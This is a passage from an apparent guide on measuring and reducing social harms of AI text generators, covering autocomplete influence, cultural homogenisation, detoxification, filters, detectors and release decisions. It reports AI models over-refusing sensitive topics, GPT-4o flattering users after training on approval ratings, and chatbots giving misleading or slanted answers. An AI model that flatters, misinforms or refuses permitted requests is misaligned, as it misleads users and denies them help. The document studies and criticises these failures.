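The experiment also did not cover autocomplete, where the suggestion always concerns whatever the person is writing about. Someone who uses it for work email will seldom see a slanted remark about the death penalty, but a student who uses it for essays on public policy will see one whenever the model has a slant. So before testing for influence, a team should count how often its users write about disputed subjects.

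Evidence conflicts on whether warnings reduce AI's influence on people. In the autocomplete experiments, researchers told people before or after that the AI was biased, but "nothing helped", Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale (*d* = −0.25). *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had just read that its training data favoured the opposing party.

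The most likely explanation is that a person who has been warned can argue back against a chatbot, whereas an autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of the writer's own sentence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how writers turn their attention to each suggestion, then rework it in their own tone and with their own experiences until the framing feels like theirs. The study was not designed to establish cause, so this explanation remains a hypothesis, but a team should not assume that a warning that works in a chat window will also work in a text box.

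### Writing style

Suggestions may also make people write alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then to write to a boss requesting leave. Some got inline suggestions from GPT-4o. Its first suggestion for the food was always pizza or sushi, and for the festival always Christmas.

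The researchers turned each essay into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content and style, and measured how closely the lists pointed in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the same direction. The average similarity between essays by an Indian and an American on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

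This could mean only that everyone moved towards GPT-4o. To see which group moved more towards the other, the researchers compared assisted essays from one country with unaided essays from the other. Assistance brought Indians closer to the Americans' natural style (*d* = 0.22) than it brought Americans to the Indians' (*d* = 0.12). The researchers also trained a program to guess a writer's country, and its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unaided essays to 83.5% on assisted ones. On the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, where always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55%. The emails mention no dishes or festivals, so the suggestions must have changed something about how people wrote.

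Essays about Diwali written without assistance described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Assisted essays tended to lose these details and focus more on sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

The direction of the change is believable, but its size is uncertain. The similarity scores come from thousands of pairs of essays by only 118 people, and treating each pair as separate evidence exaggerates the certainty, much as counting every word did in the test of care summaries. Evidence that people changed their choices is weak. Sushi appeared in none of the 24 unaided Indian essays and in 3 of the 36 assisted ones, and the figure for Christmas hardly changed.

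The paper's other claim, that Americans gained more from the suggestions, depends on how the gain is measured. Indians finished 35% faster with suggestions and Americans 30% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Indians accepted more suggestions to achieve that speedup, so each one helped them less, and they edited suggestions in slightly more of the tasks. Most users would care more about the total time saved than about the time saved per suggestion.

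A larger experiment suggests that AI's influence on writing style need not be Western. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss, each in their own language. They wrote the first unaided and could start the other two from AI drafts, one direct and one indirect and apologetic, in varying order. The researchers counted apologies, hedges and similar markers per 100 words. Unaided, the Japanese used more of them than the Americans, and each draft moved both groups towards its own style. The effect was strongest when the draft's style differed from that of the writer's culture, so Americans became more apologetic as readily as Japanese became more blunt.

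Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts are more disruptive. That is true of the emails, but it doesn't follow that people are more suggestible when a draft is foreign to them, because a mismatched draft starts further from what they would write unaided. Suppose Japanese writers use 8 markers of indirectness unaided and Americans use 4, while the indirect draft has 10 and the direct one has 2. If everyone moves halfway towards the draft they see, the Japanese writers shift by 3 with the direct draft and by 1 with the indirect one, while the Americans shift by 1 and 3 respectively.

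The researchers also chose the drafts with the greatest contrast to make an effect easier to detect, so an ordinary assistant would probably shift people less. Models already adapt to some extent, since the drafts they wrote from Japanese prompts were much more indirect than those from English ones. The experiment ended when the writer pressed "send", so it didn't test whether a Japanese manager would take offence at the blunter email, which is what an employee most needs to know. A team could find out by showing the emails to managers.

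### Flattery and emotional reliance

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had begun to flatter users. It praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so training a model on their ratings teaches it to agree.

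OpenAI's update did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. Satisfaction scores are no use for detecting flattery, because the people it harms enjoy it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives, those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers as better and were keener to use the model again. The experiments measured intentions straight after the conversation, so it is unclear how the answers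 affected whether people later apologized.

A team can easily test a chatbot for flattery by sending it the same dispute between a tenant and a landlord twice, once from each side. If the chatbot tells each party that the other is unreasonable, it is agreeing with whoever asks.

Emotional reliance takes much longer to study because it develops over weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. But participants chose how much to use it, so the study can't show whether heavier use caused these differences. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more, chatbots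 may keep them from their friends, or something else, such as a move to a new city, may increase both loneliness and chatbot use. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to vary the amount of use, for example by paying a random half of heavy users to stop for a month.

### Paid work

Text generators can reduce the demand for people who write or answer questions for a living. They can also make those people more productive, which may protect their jobs or eliminate them. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan, cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance let customer-support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. At that rate, a company needs only about 87% of its staff (1 ÷ 1.15) to handle the same number of issues, but it needs all of them if cheaper support brings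 in 15% more work.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs, but now only the other office jobs are growing. This comparison is more informative than the fall itself, because a general slump would have hit both.

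People who leave these jobs rarely move up. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs reach technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other service, sales or office work, usually for lower pay.

Yet in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to the Straits Times column. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* likewise reports rapid growth in overseas call centres and quotes an investment firm's chief economist, who thinks AI is fuelling it. This growth is compatible with the drop Revelio Labs reports, since companies may be moving work from rich countries to cheaper ones while needing fewer people overall. The Philippine total also covers more than call centres, and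 it ends in 2025, whereas Revelio Labs' steepest drop came in the latest quarter.

Punongbayan points out that growth or decline in an industry doesn't isolate the effect of AI, since hiring might have been stronger without AI. He cites an assessment by Yale's Budget Lab that found no clear link between AI use and employment in the United States. He also cites a Stanford study of American payrolls in which workers aged 22 to 25 fell behind in occupations exposed to AI, largely because companies hired fewer of them. If that is right, counts of layoffs will miss most of the harm, because they leave out people who weren't hired.

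A better design compares similar workers who are more and less exposed to the technology, before and after it arrives. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) does this for freelancers on an online marketplace. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who sold writing got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, relative to those in less affected trades. These are early effects of a much weaker model than today's, and writers who left the marketplace may have found work elsewhere.

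A single product team cannot measure its effect on a labour market, but it can ask a customer which people do the work now and check after six months whether they have different tasks, fewer hours or no job. It should also ask about trainees, because if the software takes over the simple queries on which new staff used to learn, the effects of the lost training will become clear only when the experienced staff retire.

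### Scams and disinformation

Deliberate misuse is the hardest of these harms to measure, because people who run scams and propaganda campaigns hide what they do, and the victim of a convincing email can't tell whether a machine wrote it. The number of known cases depends on how hard people looked. Testers can more easily measure whether a product repeats lies that others have planted. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, questioned chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. Propaganda could also come from the company that runs a chatbot or anyone who can alter its instructions. Velez and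 colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. Users noticed because the remarks were so out of place, and a subtler slant might have lasted longer. A company can guard against this by asking the live product a fixed set of political questions every day and investigating any sudden change in the answers.

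## Reducing harm before and after text is generated

A team that finds a harm can try to reduce it at several points. It can change the text a model learns from, the later stages of training, the instructions in the prompt, what the software lets through, how the screen presents a draft, or who reads the draft before it goes out. It can also decide that the product shouldn't write some things at all. Changes to training reach every product built on the model, but usually only the model's developer can make them. Any team can take the other measures, but they don't change the model.

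### Filtering the training data

The web pages used to train LLMs include a lot of abuse and pornography. Developers screen them before training, using either a list of banned words or a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to predict whether a text is toxic. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2024 which found that this screening makes unsafe output rarer but lowers scores on general benchmarks.

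Researchers ran four content filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. These figures exaggerate how much text the filter would remove from a model's training data, because the sample contained only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, but the gaps between groups are still large. Another filter, a classifier, flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts.

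Mistakes at this stage are expensive to fix because the developer has to retrain the model. They are also hard to trace, because if a chatbot gives answers with little detail about gender transition, nobody can tell from those answers which pages were missing from the training data. Before training starts, developers can more easily count how much text about each group a filter removes, and Stranisci and colleagues want them to publish these counts along with their word lists.

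### Post-training and minority language

In post-training, an LLM usually learns from a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. Post-training can reduce harm, as OpenAI's tests for gender stereotypes showed.

Making a model less toxic can also make it worse for minorities. The best-known demonstration is *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), which tested four methods on GPT-2, a 2019 model. One method trained the model further on harmless comments, and two others steered it away from toxic wording as it generated text. The fourth and simplest generated ten continuations and kept the one a classifier rated least toxic.

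All four methods reduced toxic output. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token is as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely ones. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English associated with white speakers, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". When another method, which had an adjustable strength, was switched off, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations also found that the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when a prompt was in African American English.

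Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods relied on. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. And because much online abuse targets minorities, words like "Muslim" appear disproportionately often in toxic comments. A classifier trained on these labels treats both the dialect and such words as signs of toxicity.

GPT-2 is obsolete, but newer models show related problems. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and answers in mainstream English and in a machine translation into African American English. On average, the models were 4 percentage points less accurate at predicting people's preferences in the translation. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model rightly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN, but it reversed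 that ranking in the translated version.

All 17 models also gave higher average scores to answers in mainstream English. But when the researchers used tweets and speech from real people, 11 models gave the African American English versions the higher average score. Clumsy translation, as well as dialect, may therefore have lowered the scores in the first test, and it may also have contributed to the drop in accuracy.

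*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses real tweets instead. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six LLMs from 2024 and 2025 preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Google's Gemini generated the standard versions, so the result may partly reflect a preference for machine-written text. Neither study compared models before and after post-training, so it is unclear how much that stage contributes. But there is no good evidence that newer methods have solved the problem.

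### Two training methods from 2026

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, try to correct the reward model itself. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of answers in which a person preferred one, and label each pair with a group, such as the gender of the user or of the people in the question.
2. Have the reward model score both answers. If the preferred answer gets $r_1$ and the other gets $r_2$, the model's predicted probability that a person would prefer the first is

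$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

3. Average $p$ within each group. The gap between the averages measures how much better the model predicts preferences for one group than for another.
4. Train the model to minimise its prediction error plus $\lambda\times(\text{gap}-\text{tolerance})$. The weight $\lambda$ grows for as long as the gap exceeds the tolerance.

For example, scores of 2 and 1 give *p* ≈ 0.73. If the average were 0.73 for women and 0.65 for men, with a tolerance of 0.02, the penalty would keep growing until training had narrowed the gap from 0.08 to about 0.02.

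The researchers tested three small models on BBQ, a set of questions about people. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that there isn't enough information. Gemma 2 2B's bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8, where 0 means no bias, and its accuracy hardly changed (63.9% before and 63.2% after). The other two models' bias scores fell from 11.9 to 9.2 and from 11.4 to 9.1.

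These comparisons are with the original models. A better baseline would be a reward model trained on the same data without the penalty, since any extra training might have helped. The researchers prove that an LLM trained with a fair reward model will be at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward model, apart from a small error. They didn't retrain an LLM to check this, and used the reward model only to choose among answers. The method also needs group labels and enough examples from the smallest group. Part of the error shrinks with the square root of that group's size, so halving that part takes four times as many examples.

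Islam (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation*, deals with messages that urge people to support climate action or get vaccinated. The messages are supposed to vary with the reader's age, gender and region, but a model may also address men more forcefully than women. Islam's method keeps the useful variation and reduces the rest:

1. A small model writes 440 messages, which form pairs that differ only in the reader's gender or age group.
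2. A larger model revises them. In some versions of the method, it sees both messages in a pair and makes their tone and persuasive pressure more alike.
3. Software discards revisions that fit the reader too poorly or make another difference between groups much worse.
4. From the rest, it keeps each candidate that no other candidate beats, meaning that none is at least as good on every measure and better on one. These form the "Pareto frontier". A weighted score then picks a winner.
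5. The small model trains on the winners. In some versions, it also learns from pairs of better and worse candidates.

The table shows the original model and two versions of the method. The persuasion gap covers features such as commands and expressions of certainty, and a smaller gap is better. A higher fit means the message better suits its intended reader.

| Subject and model | Persuasion gap, men and women | Formality gap, men and women | Fit to the reader |
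|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, original | 0.833 | 0.071 | 0.954 |
| Climate, trained on better and worse candidates | 0.759 | 0.007 | 0.947 |
| Climate, trained on revised pairs | 0.877 | 0.039 | 0.958 |
| Vaccination, original | 0.844 | 0.035 | 0.959 |
| Vaccination, trained on better and worse candidates | 0.927 | 0.045 | 0.950 |
| Vaccination, trained on revised pairs | 0.747 | 0.007 | 0.962 |

Training on better and worse candidates reduced both gaps for climate messages and increased both for vaccination messages. Training on revised pairs worked very well for vaccination but widened the persuasion gap for climate. Some of this may be chance, because each model wrote only one message per combination and software did all the scoring. Even so, a team can't assume that a method that worked on one subject will work on another. Islam recommends choosing a model by several measures at once and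 limiting how much any of them may worsen.

### Prompts

Changing the prompt is the easiest measure, since a team can add or remove an instruction such as "Don't assume anyone's gender" in a minute. But the results are hard to predict. As earlier examples showed, an instruction to avoid bias can make a model worse at recognising relevant differences, or even widen a racial gap.

Prompting also did less than activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model as it writes, to stop models from correcting African American English. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on thousands of tweets in African American English and standard English and calculated the average difference between the two. They then added a small amount of that difference to the four layers of the network where they found a change would help most. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American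 English*, steering moved the models towards the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative and largely preserved their standard English.

Steering requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. It also shouldn't be on by default, since many people don't want a machine to imitate their dialect. A sensible use would be an editing tool that lets writers choose to keep their dialect.

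When a prompt fails, the model typically follows it in only some answers or applies it too broadly. For example, a chatbot told not to assume gender may start calling a user's mother "they". The team also has to repeat its tests whenever the prompt or the model changes.

### Blocklists and other output filters

About a fifth of the practitioners whom Zhou and colleagues surveyed regularly used blocklists, which stop a system from answering or showing its output when certain words or phrases appear. An interviewee called them "understandable and explainable and adjustable", which is an advantage when the system makes a mistake. A team can add a word the same day an embarrassing output appears. If a customer complains that the system blocked something harmless, anyone can find the word responsible and remove it.

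The same interviewee doubted that the coverage was good. A great deal of harmful text contains no banned word. No list of slurs would catch Amina's reference, or a sentence claiming that people are worth less the darker their skin is. Banning "breast" to stop pornography also blocks advice on breast cancer.

The words on these lists are often ones that minorities need. People reclaim slurs, quote insults to object to them, and ask about sex and health in plain terms. Another of the interviewees pointed out that a system that refuses sensitive subjects will refuse the ones that marginalised people care about more. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, for example, would discuss Christianity but not Islam, according to a 2018 report that Xu and colleagues cite. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) reports that comedians met the same problem in chatbots. One found that a model wouldn't write a comic monologue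 about an Asian woman but readily wrote one from the perspective of a white man.

A classifier can in principle do better because it processes the whole text. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on identity terms such as "black". All five missed indirectly expressed hate and wrongly blocked reclaimed slurs and replies opposing hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

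Filters can also penalise dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) examines filters for image generators, some of which read the user's prompt. One of these blocked harmless prompts 28 percentage points more often when they were in Chicano English. A comparable amount of misspelling didn't explain the gap, which suggests that the filter was reacting to the dialect itself. There was almost no gap for Indian English.

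Filtering software is cheap. Two of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues tested were free, and at the others' list prices, checking a million outputs of 500 characters each would cost between $400 and $2,500. The bigger problem is for users whose harmless text the filter blocks. In a hypothetical example, a system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter blocks 80% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. It would block 800 harmful outputs and 19,980 harmless ones.

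| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 800 | 19,980 | 20,780 |
| Let through | 200 | 979,020 | 979,220 |

Only 800 of the 20,780 blocked texts are harmful, which is under 4%, because harmless texts are so common that 2% of them far outnumber 80% of the harmful ones. The filter still cuts the number of harmful texts that reach people from 1,000 to 200, but whether that makes it worthwhile depends on how much harm it does by blocking harmless texts. Losing a suggested email reply is a small nuisance, but someone who gets no answer about an overdose could die.

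An average of 2% can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 50,000 of the harmless texts concern a minority, and the filter blocks 10% of them, or 5,000. If the overall rate is still 2%, the filter blocks only about 1.6% of the other harmless texts. The texts about the minority then make up about 5% of the harmless texts but a quarter of those blocked.

A team should keep a record of the text its filter blocks and regularly read a sample, because people complain about harmful text that gets through but seldom notice harmless text that has been blocked. Reading all 20,780 texts at 30 seconds each would take 173 hours, but a few hundred are enough to reveal a 10% error rate for one group if the team samples that group separately.

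### Interface design

An interface can sometimes let users resolve an ambiguity that the model would otherwise guess at. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate used to translate the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" as "he is a doctor". In December 2018, it began to offer both a feminine and a masculine translation (Johnson, 2018, *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*). Software from the business summariser Agolo couldn't always tell which person a pronoun referred to, so it quoted several sentences to give readers more context.

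These designs take up space and give the user more to read, and they are practical only when there are few alternatives. A sentence about a doctor, a nurse and a patient would need eight versions to cover every combination of "he" and "she". Users may also choose whichever option comes first, as some may have done with Smart Reply. A team can check for this by swapping the order for a random half of users. If most people in both halves choose the first option, the system is still influencing their choices.

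### Human review

A person who reads every draft can catch faults that no filter has a rule for, but the reading takes time. If the housing association's officers spend two minutes on each of their 200 weekly letters about unpaid rent, that comes to almost seven hours a week, and a busy officer will be tempted to skim.

There are good reasons to doubt that reviewers catch most biased drafts. Few of the people who wrote with an opinionated assistant noticed its slant. Reviewers also bring their own biases, as the labels used to detoxify GPT-2 show. People can see some bias only when they compare drafts, as with Amina's and Daniel's references.

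People also disagree about what to remove. Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences from their study, and the students agreed on 85% of them. The students would have kept about 90% of what the automatic systems flagged. The researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not a general error rate for filters. Some of the students' reasons also conflicted. They wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work because the ads treated women as objects, and to keep others because removing them would make sex workers invisible.

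None of these studies measured how often reviewers catch a biased or false draft during ordinary work. A team therefore needs to measure its own rate, which it can do by planting errors in drafts. It can also make reviewing easier by putting the source next to the draft and listing the facts that the draft should contain. Approval times can help reveal poor review, since officers who approve nearly every letter within ten seconds probably aren't reading them.

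Review can also harm the reviewers. Hartmann and colleagues describe content moderators outside the Global North who earn as little as $1.80 an hour reading distressing material, and many of whom suffer serious mental health problems.

### Not generating the text

In January 2018, a Google researcher was testing Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. When the researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week", the software suggested asking "Do you want to meet him?" For a nurse, it suggested "her", according to *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019). The team of about 15 people tried several remedies, but none was both free of bias and worth the effort, so they removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

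Google told Mashable that it had dealt with the problem before the feature launched in May 2018, so the public never had a version that suggested gendered pronouns. The ban affected fewer than 1% of suggestions, according to *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*, a Reuters report that Global News published that November. It also applied to Smart Reply.

Gmail's ban on suggesting gendered pronouns applied even when the right pronoun was obvious. For example, Gmail wouldn't suggest "her" after "My sister is visiting and I'd love you to meet". The ban did not cover other gendered words, and Google's phone keyboard still completed "police" as "policeman" at the time. The decision was still sensible, because users lost only a few keystrokes, while suggesting pronouns risked insulting somebody they were writing about.

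That reasoning doesn't justify every ban. Google's writing tools also avoided mentioning tragic events and Google's business rivals. The first ban protects grieving users, but the second mainly protects Google. Refusing to discuss a topic also does far more harm when a person needs an answer. A chatbot that won't discuss suicide should at least direct the user to someone who will, as the system for parents of sick newborns referred them to a medic.

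Users rarely complain when a ban blocks a suggestion, because they never saw it. To find out how its bans affect users, a team has to count how often the product offers no suggestion, by topic and by group. Such a count would have shown that some reply tools offered nothing when a message named a country.

### Detecting AI text afterwards

Schools, employers and publishers also use detectors to identify machine-written submissions. These can harm people who have never used a text generator. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) reports that one public detector flagged 56% of formal essays that native English-speaking students had written themselves, at a setting that should wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary human text.

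The reason is that an LLM writes predictable text, and so do careful writers. An ideal detector would compare how likely a text $x$ is to come from each:

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{P(x\mid \text{AI})}{P(x\mid \text{human})}$$

Suppose a polished sentence has a probability of 8 in a million whether the writer is an LLM or a good student. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the sentence gives no clue to who wrote it. Smirnov argues that many detectors in effect use only the numerator, the probability that an LLM would write the sentence, and leave out the probability that a good student would.

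His experiments support this. When he corrected the grammar in essays by non-native speakers, their scores rose by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When he made an LLM choose its words more randomly, 86 of 100 texts that a detector had caught now passed as human.

People disagree about whether detectors can be stopped from falsely accusing formal writers. Several researchers have developed ways to remove an unwanted signal from a model, which would work if detection depended little on predictability. Smirnov argues that predictability is the main signal that still works on text from an LLM the detector has never seen. He tried six families of remedies, and none reduced the false accusations while preserving detection of unfamiliar LLMs. Among 56 public detectors, he found none that was both fair to formal writers and good at recognising new LLMs.

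But his results include some partial remedies. Two existing detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, adjust for how predictable a text would normally be, and they didn't rate formal writers as more machine-like than informal ones. The tradeoff is that Binoculars caught only 16% of text from new LLMs, compared with 97% for a trained detector at the same rate of false alarms. A school might reasonably accept that tradeoff. Adjusting a detector on formal essays cut false alarms from 68% to 42%, though an aggressive adjustment could raise them to 80% for another group. The only real solution he found was to train the detector on labelled human writing from every population it will judge, which is a lot of work.

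Smirnov also offers a proof that no adjustment to the score can equalise the false flags. The proof assumes that the bias runs along a single dimension, which fits his measurements on familiar text better than those on text from new LLMs. His experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof, but a remedy he didn't try might still work. In the meantime, a school that uses a detector should treat a flag as a reason to talk to the student and look at earlier drafts. To avoid a flag, a student would have to write less conventionally, which schools would not normally want to encourage.

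## Releasing a system and answering for its errors

No remedy removes every harm, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable. Suppose a council wants a tool that summarises care records for its social workers. Before running the final tests, the team should write down which results would justify release, with a limit for each serious harm on its list. Otherwise it may end up like the teams that had scores but had never decided which were too low.

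One condition for release might be that none of 600 test summaries leaves out a need that affects someone's safety, such as a risk of choking. Even with no omissions in 600, the true rate could be about 0.5%. If the tool writes 2,000 summaries a week, that would be ten with such an omission, and the council has to judge whether social workers would catch them. It could also release the tool only for routine annual reviews, not emergencies.

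The person who can stop a release shouldn't be someone whose job depends on the launch date. A contractor recalled that while New York City was building its MyCity chatbot to answer business owners' questions, the question in every conversation was "How do we get to yes?", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). That person should also be free to act on doubts that test results don't reflect. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users passed its tests, even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

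The written record should list the version tested, the results, any condition the tool failed to meet, and who accepted the failure and why. It should also name someone who can switch the tool off, even at weekends, and state which faults would justify doing so and what staff would use instead.

### A reporting card for fairness

Outsiders can't judge a test result unless they know how the team got it. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, show this with one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had it write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, using four kinds of request, and counted the texts that contained stereotyped keywords. For the worst-affected group, the rate was 23% in stories, 13% in notes on a workplace incident, 6.5% in descriptions of job applicants and 4% in HR memos. If an auditor's limit were 5%, the model would pass only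 when tested on HR memos.

Each rate comes from 200 texts, so the memos passed with 8 stereotyped texts and would have failed with 11. The gap between 8 memos and 46 stories is much too large to be due to chance. Vladimirova and colleagues conclude that the verdict depends on which prompts the auditor chooses. But both verdicts could be right, because a tool for writing stories and a tool for writing memos are different products. Under either interpretation, readers can learn little from a passing result unless they know which prompts were used.

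They propose a "Fairness Card" with eight compulsory fields. The table fills one in for the council's imaginary tool.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and system | Version 3 of the summariser, tested with its live prompt and filters |
| Intended use | Summaries for social workers who can open the full record. Excluded: child protection, and deciding who gets care |
| Harms measured | Omitted needs, milder wording for one group, and refusals to summarise |
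| Groups | Women and men, Black and White, and all four combinations. Not tested: other ethnic groups, and disability |
| Prompts and procedure | 150 records, each in four versions that differ only in gender and ethnicity, summarised three times. Refusals count as results. Excluded: records not in English |
| Measures and limits | Two social workers check each summary against a list of needs. The tool fails if any safety need is missing, or if other needs differ between versions of more than 3 records |
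| Remedies and their costs | An instruction to list every need made summaries a fifth longer |
| Monitoring | Staff read 100 summaries a week and repeat the full test after every change |

The exclusions may be the most useful entries, because they let a buyer see at once that nobody has tested the tool on records about Asian clients. Vladimirova and colleagues would accept a shorter card for an academic paper, but want the card for a commercial product to cover all of it, including its filters and refusals.

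Critics of such documents expect companies to fill them in and carry on as before. Vladimirova and colleagues concede that a company could choose flattering prompts and that a card can't settle which harms matter. They respond that the card standardises disclosure and leaves the definition of fairness open. That is a reasonable defence, but it only works if somebody reads the card critically, and a buyer should still try its own prompts.

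### Monitoring after release

Staff should read a random sample of real output, since users' records and requests will differ from the test set. If one summary in 200 has a serious fault, someone who reads 100 summaries a week has a 39% chance of finding at least one faulty summary in the first week (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) and an 87% chance within four weeks. Staff should also take separate samples for small groups.

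Complaints help to find faults but don't reliably show how common they are. MyCity's chatbot received more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 users rated an answer, 50 of them negatively, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The auditors reported that 71% of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied. The city's technology office preferred a figure of about 2.25%, roughly the 50 negative ratings divided by all the questions. Neither figure measures the share of all users who were dissatisfied, which could be anywhere from about 2%, if everyone who stayed silent was happy, to 99%, if none of them were.

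People cannot complain about how a summary describes them unless they see it. The council should therefore tell clients when software has drafted their summary, show it to them on request and give them a way to correct it.

The team should repeat its tests whenever the model, the prompt or the documents behind the tool change, including when a supplier makes the change. It helps to use the same records before and after. Suppose the old version leaves out a need in 20 of 1,000 records and the new one in 30, with 22 records getting worse and 12 getting better. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight, so the team should test more records before blaming the update. Vladimirova and colleagues want companies to publish such changes.

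Checking a care summary requires reading a stranger's care record, so the council should protect privacy by restricting who can do so and how long it keeps the copies. But if it deletes the copies after 30 days, nobody can investigate a complaint about a summary from two months ago.

The team may also not know which group people belong to. Guessing ethnicity from names would misclassify many of them. Leaving out everyone whose ethnicity is missing could hide a problem, because people with incomplete records may also get the worst summaries. It is better to report "not recorded" as a separate group and to ask a sample of clients for their ethnicity, with the option to decline. Counterfactual tests don't require the real clients' ethnicity, but they can't show how well the tool serves those clients.

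### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused the request. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

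The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care and had been careless, that the chatbot's information was wrong or misleading, and that they had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

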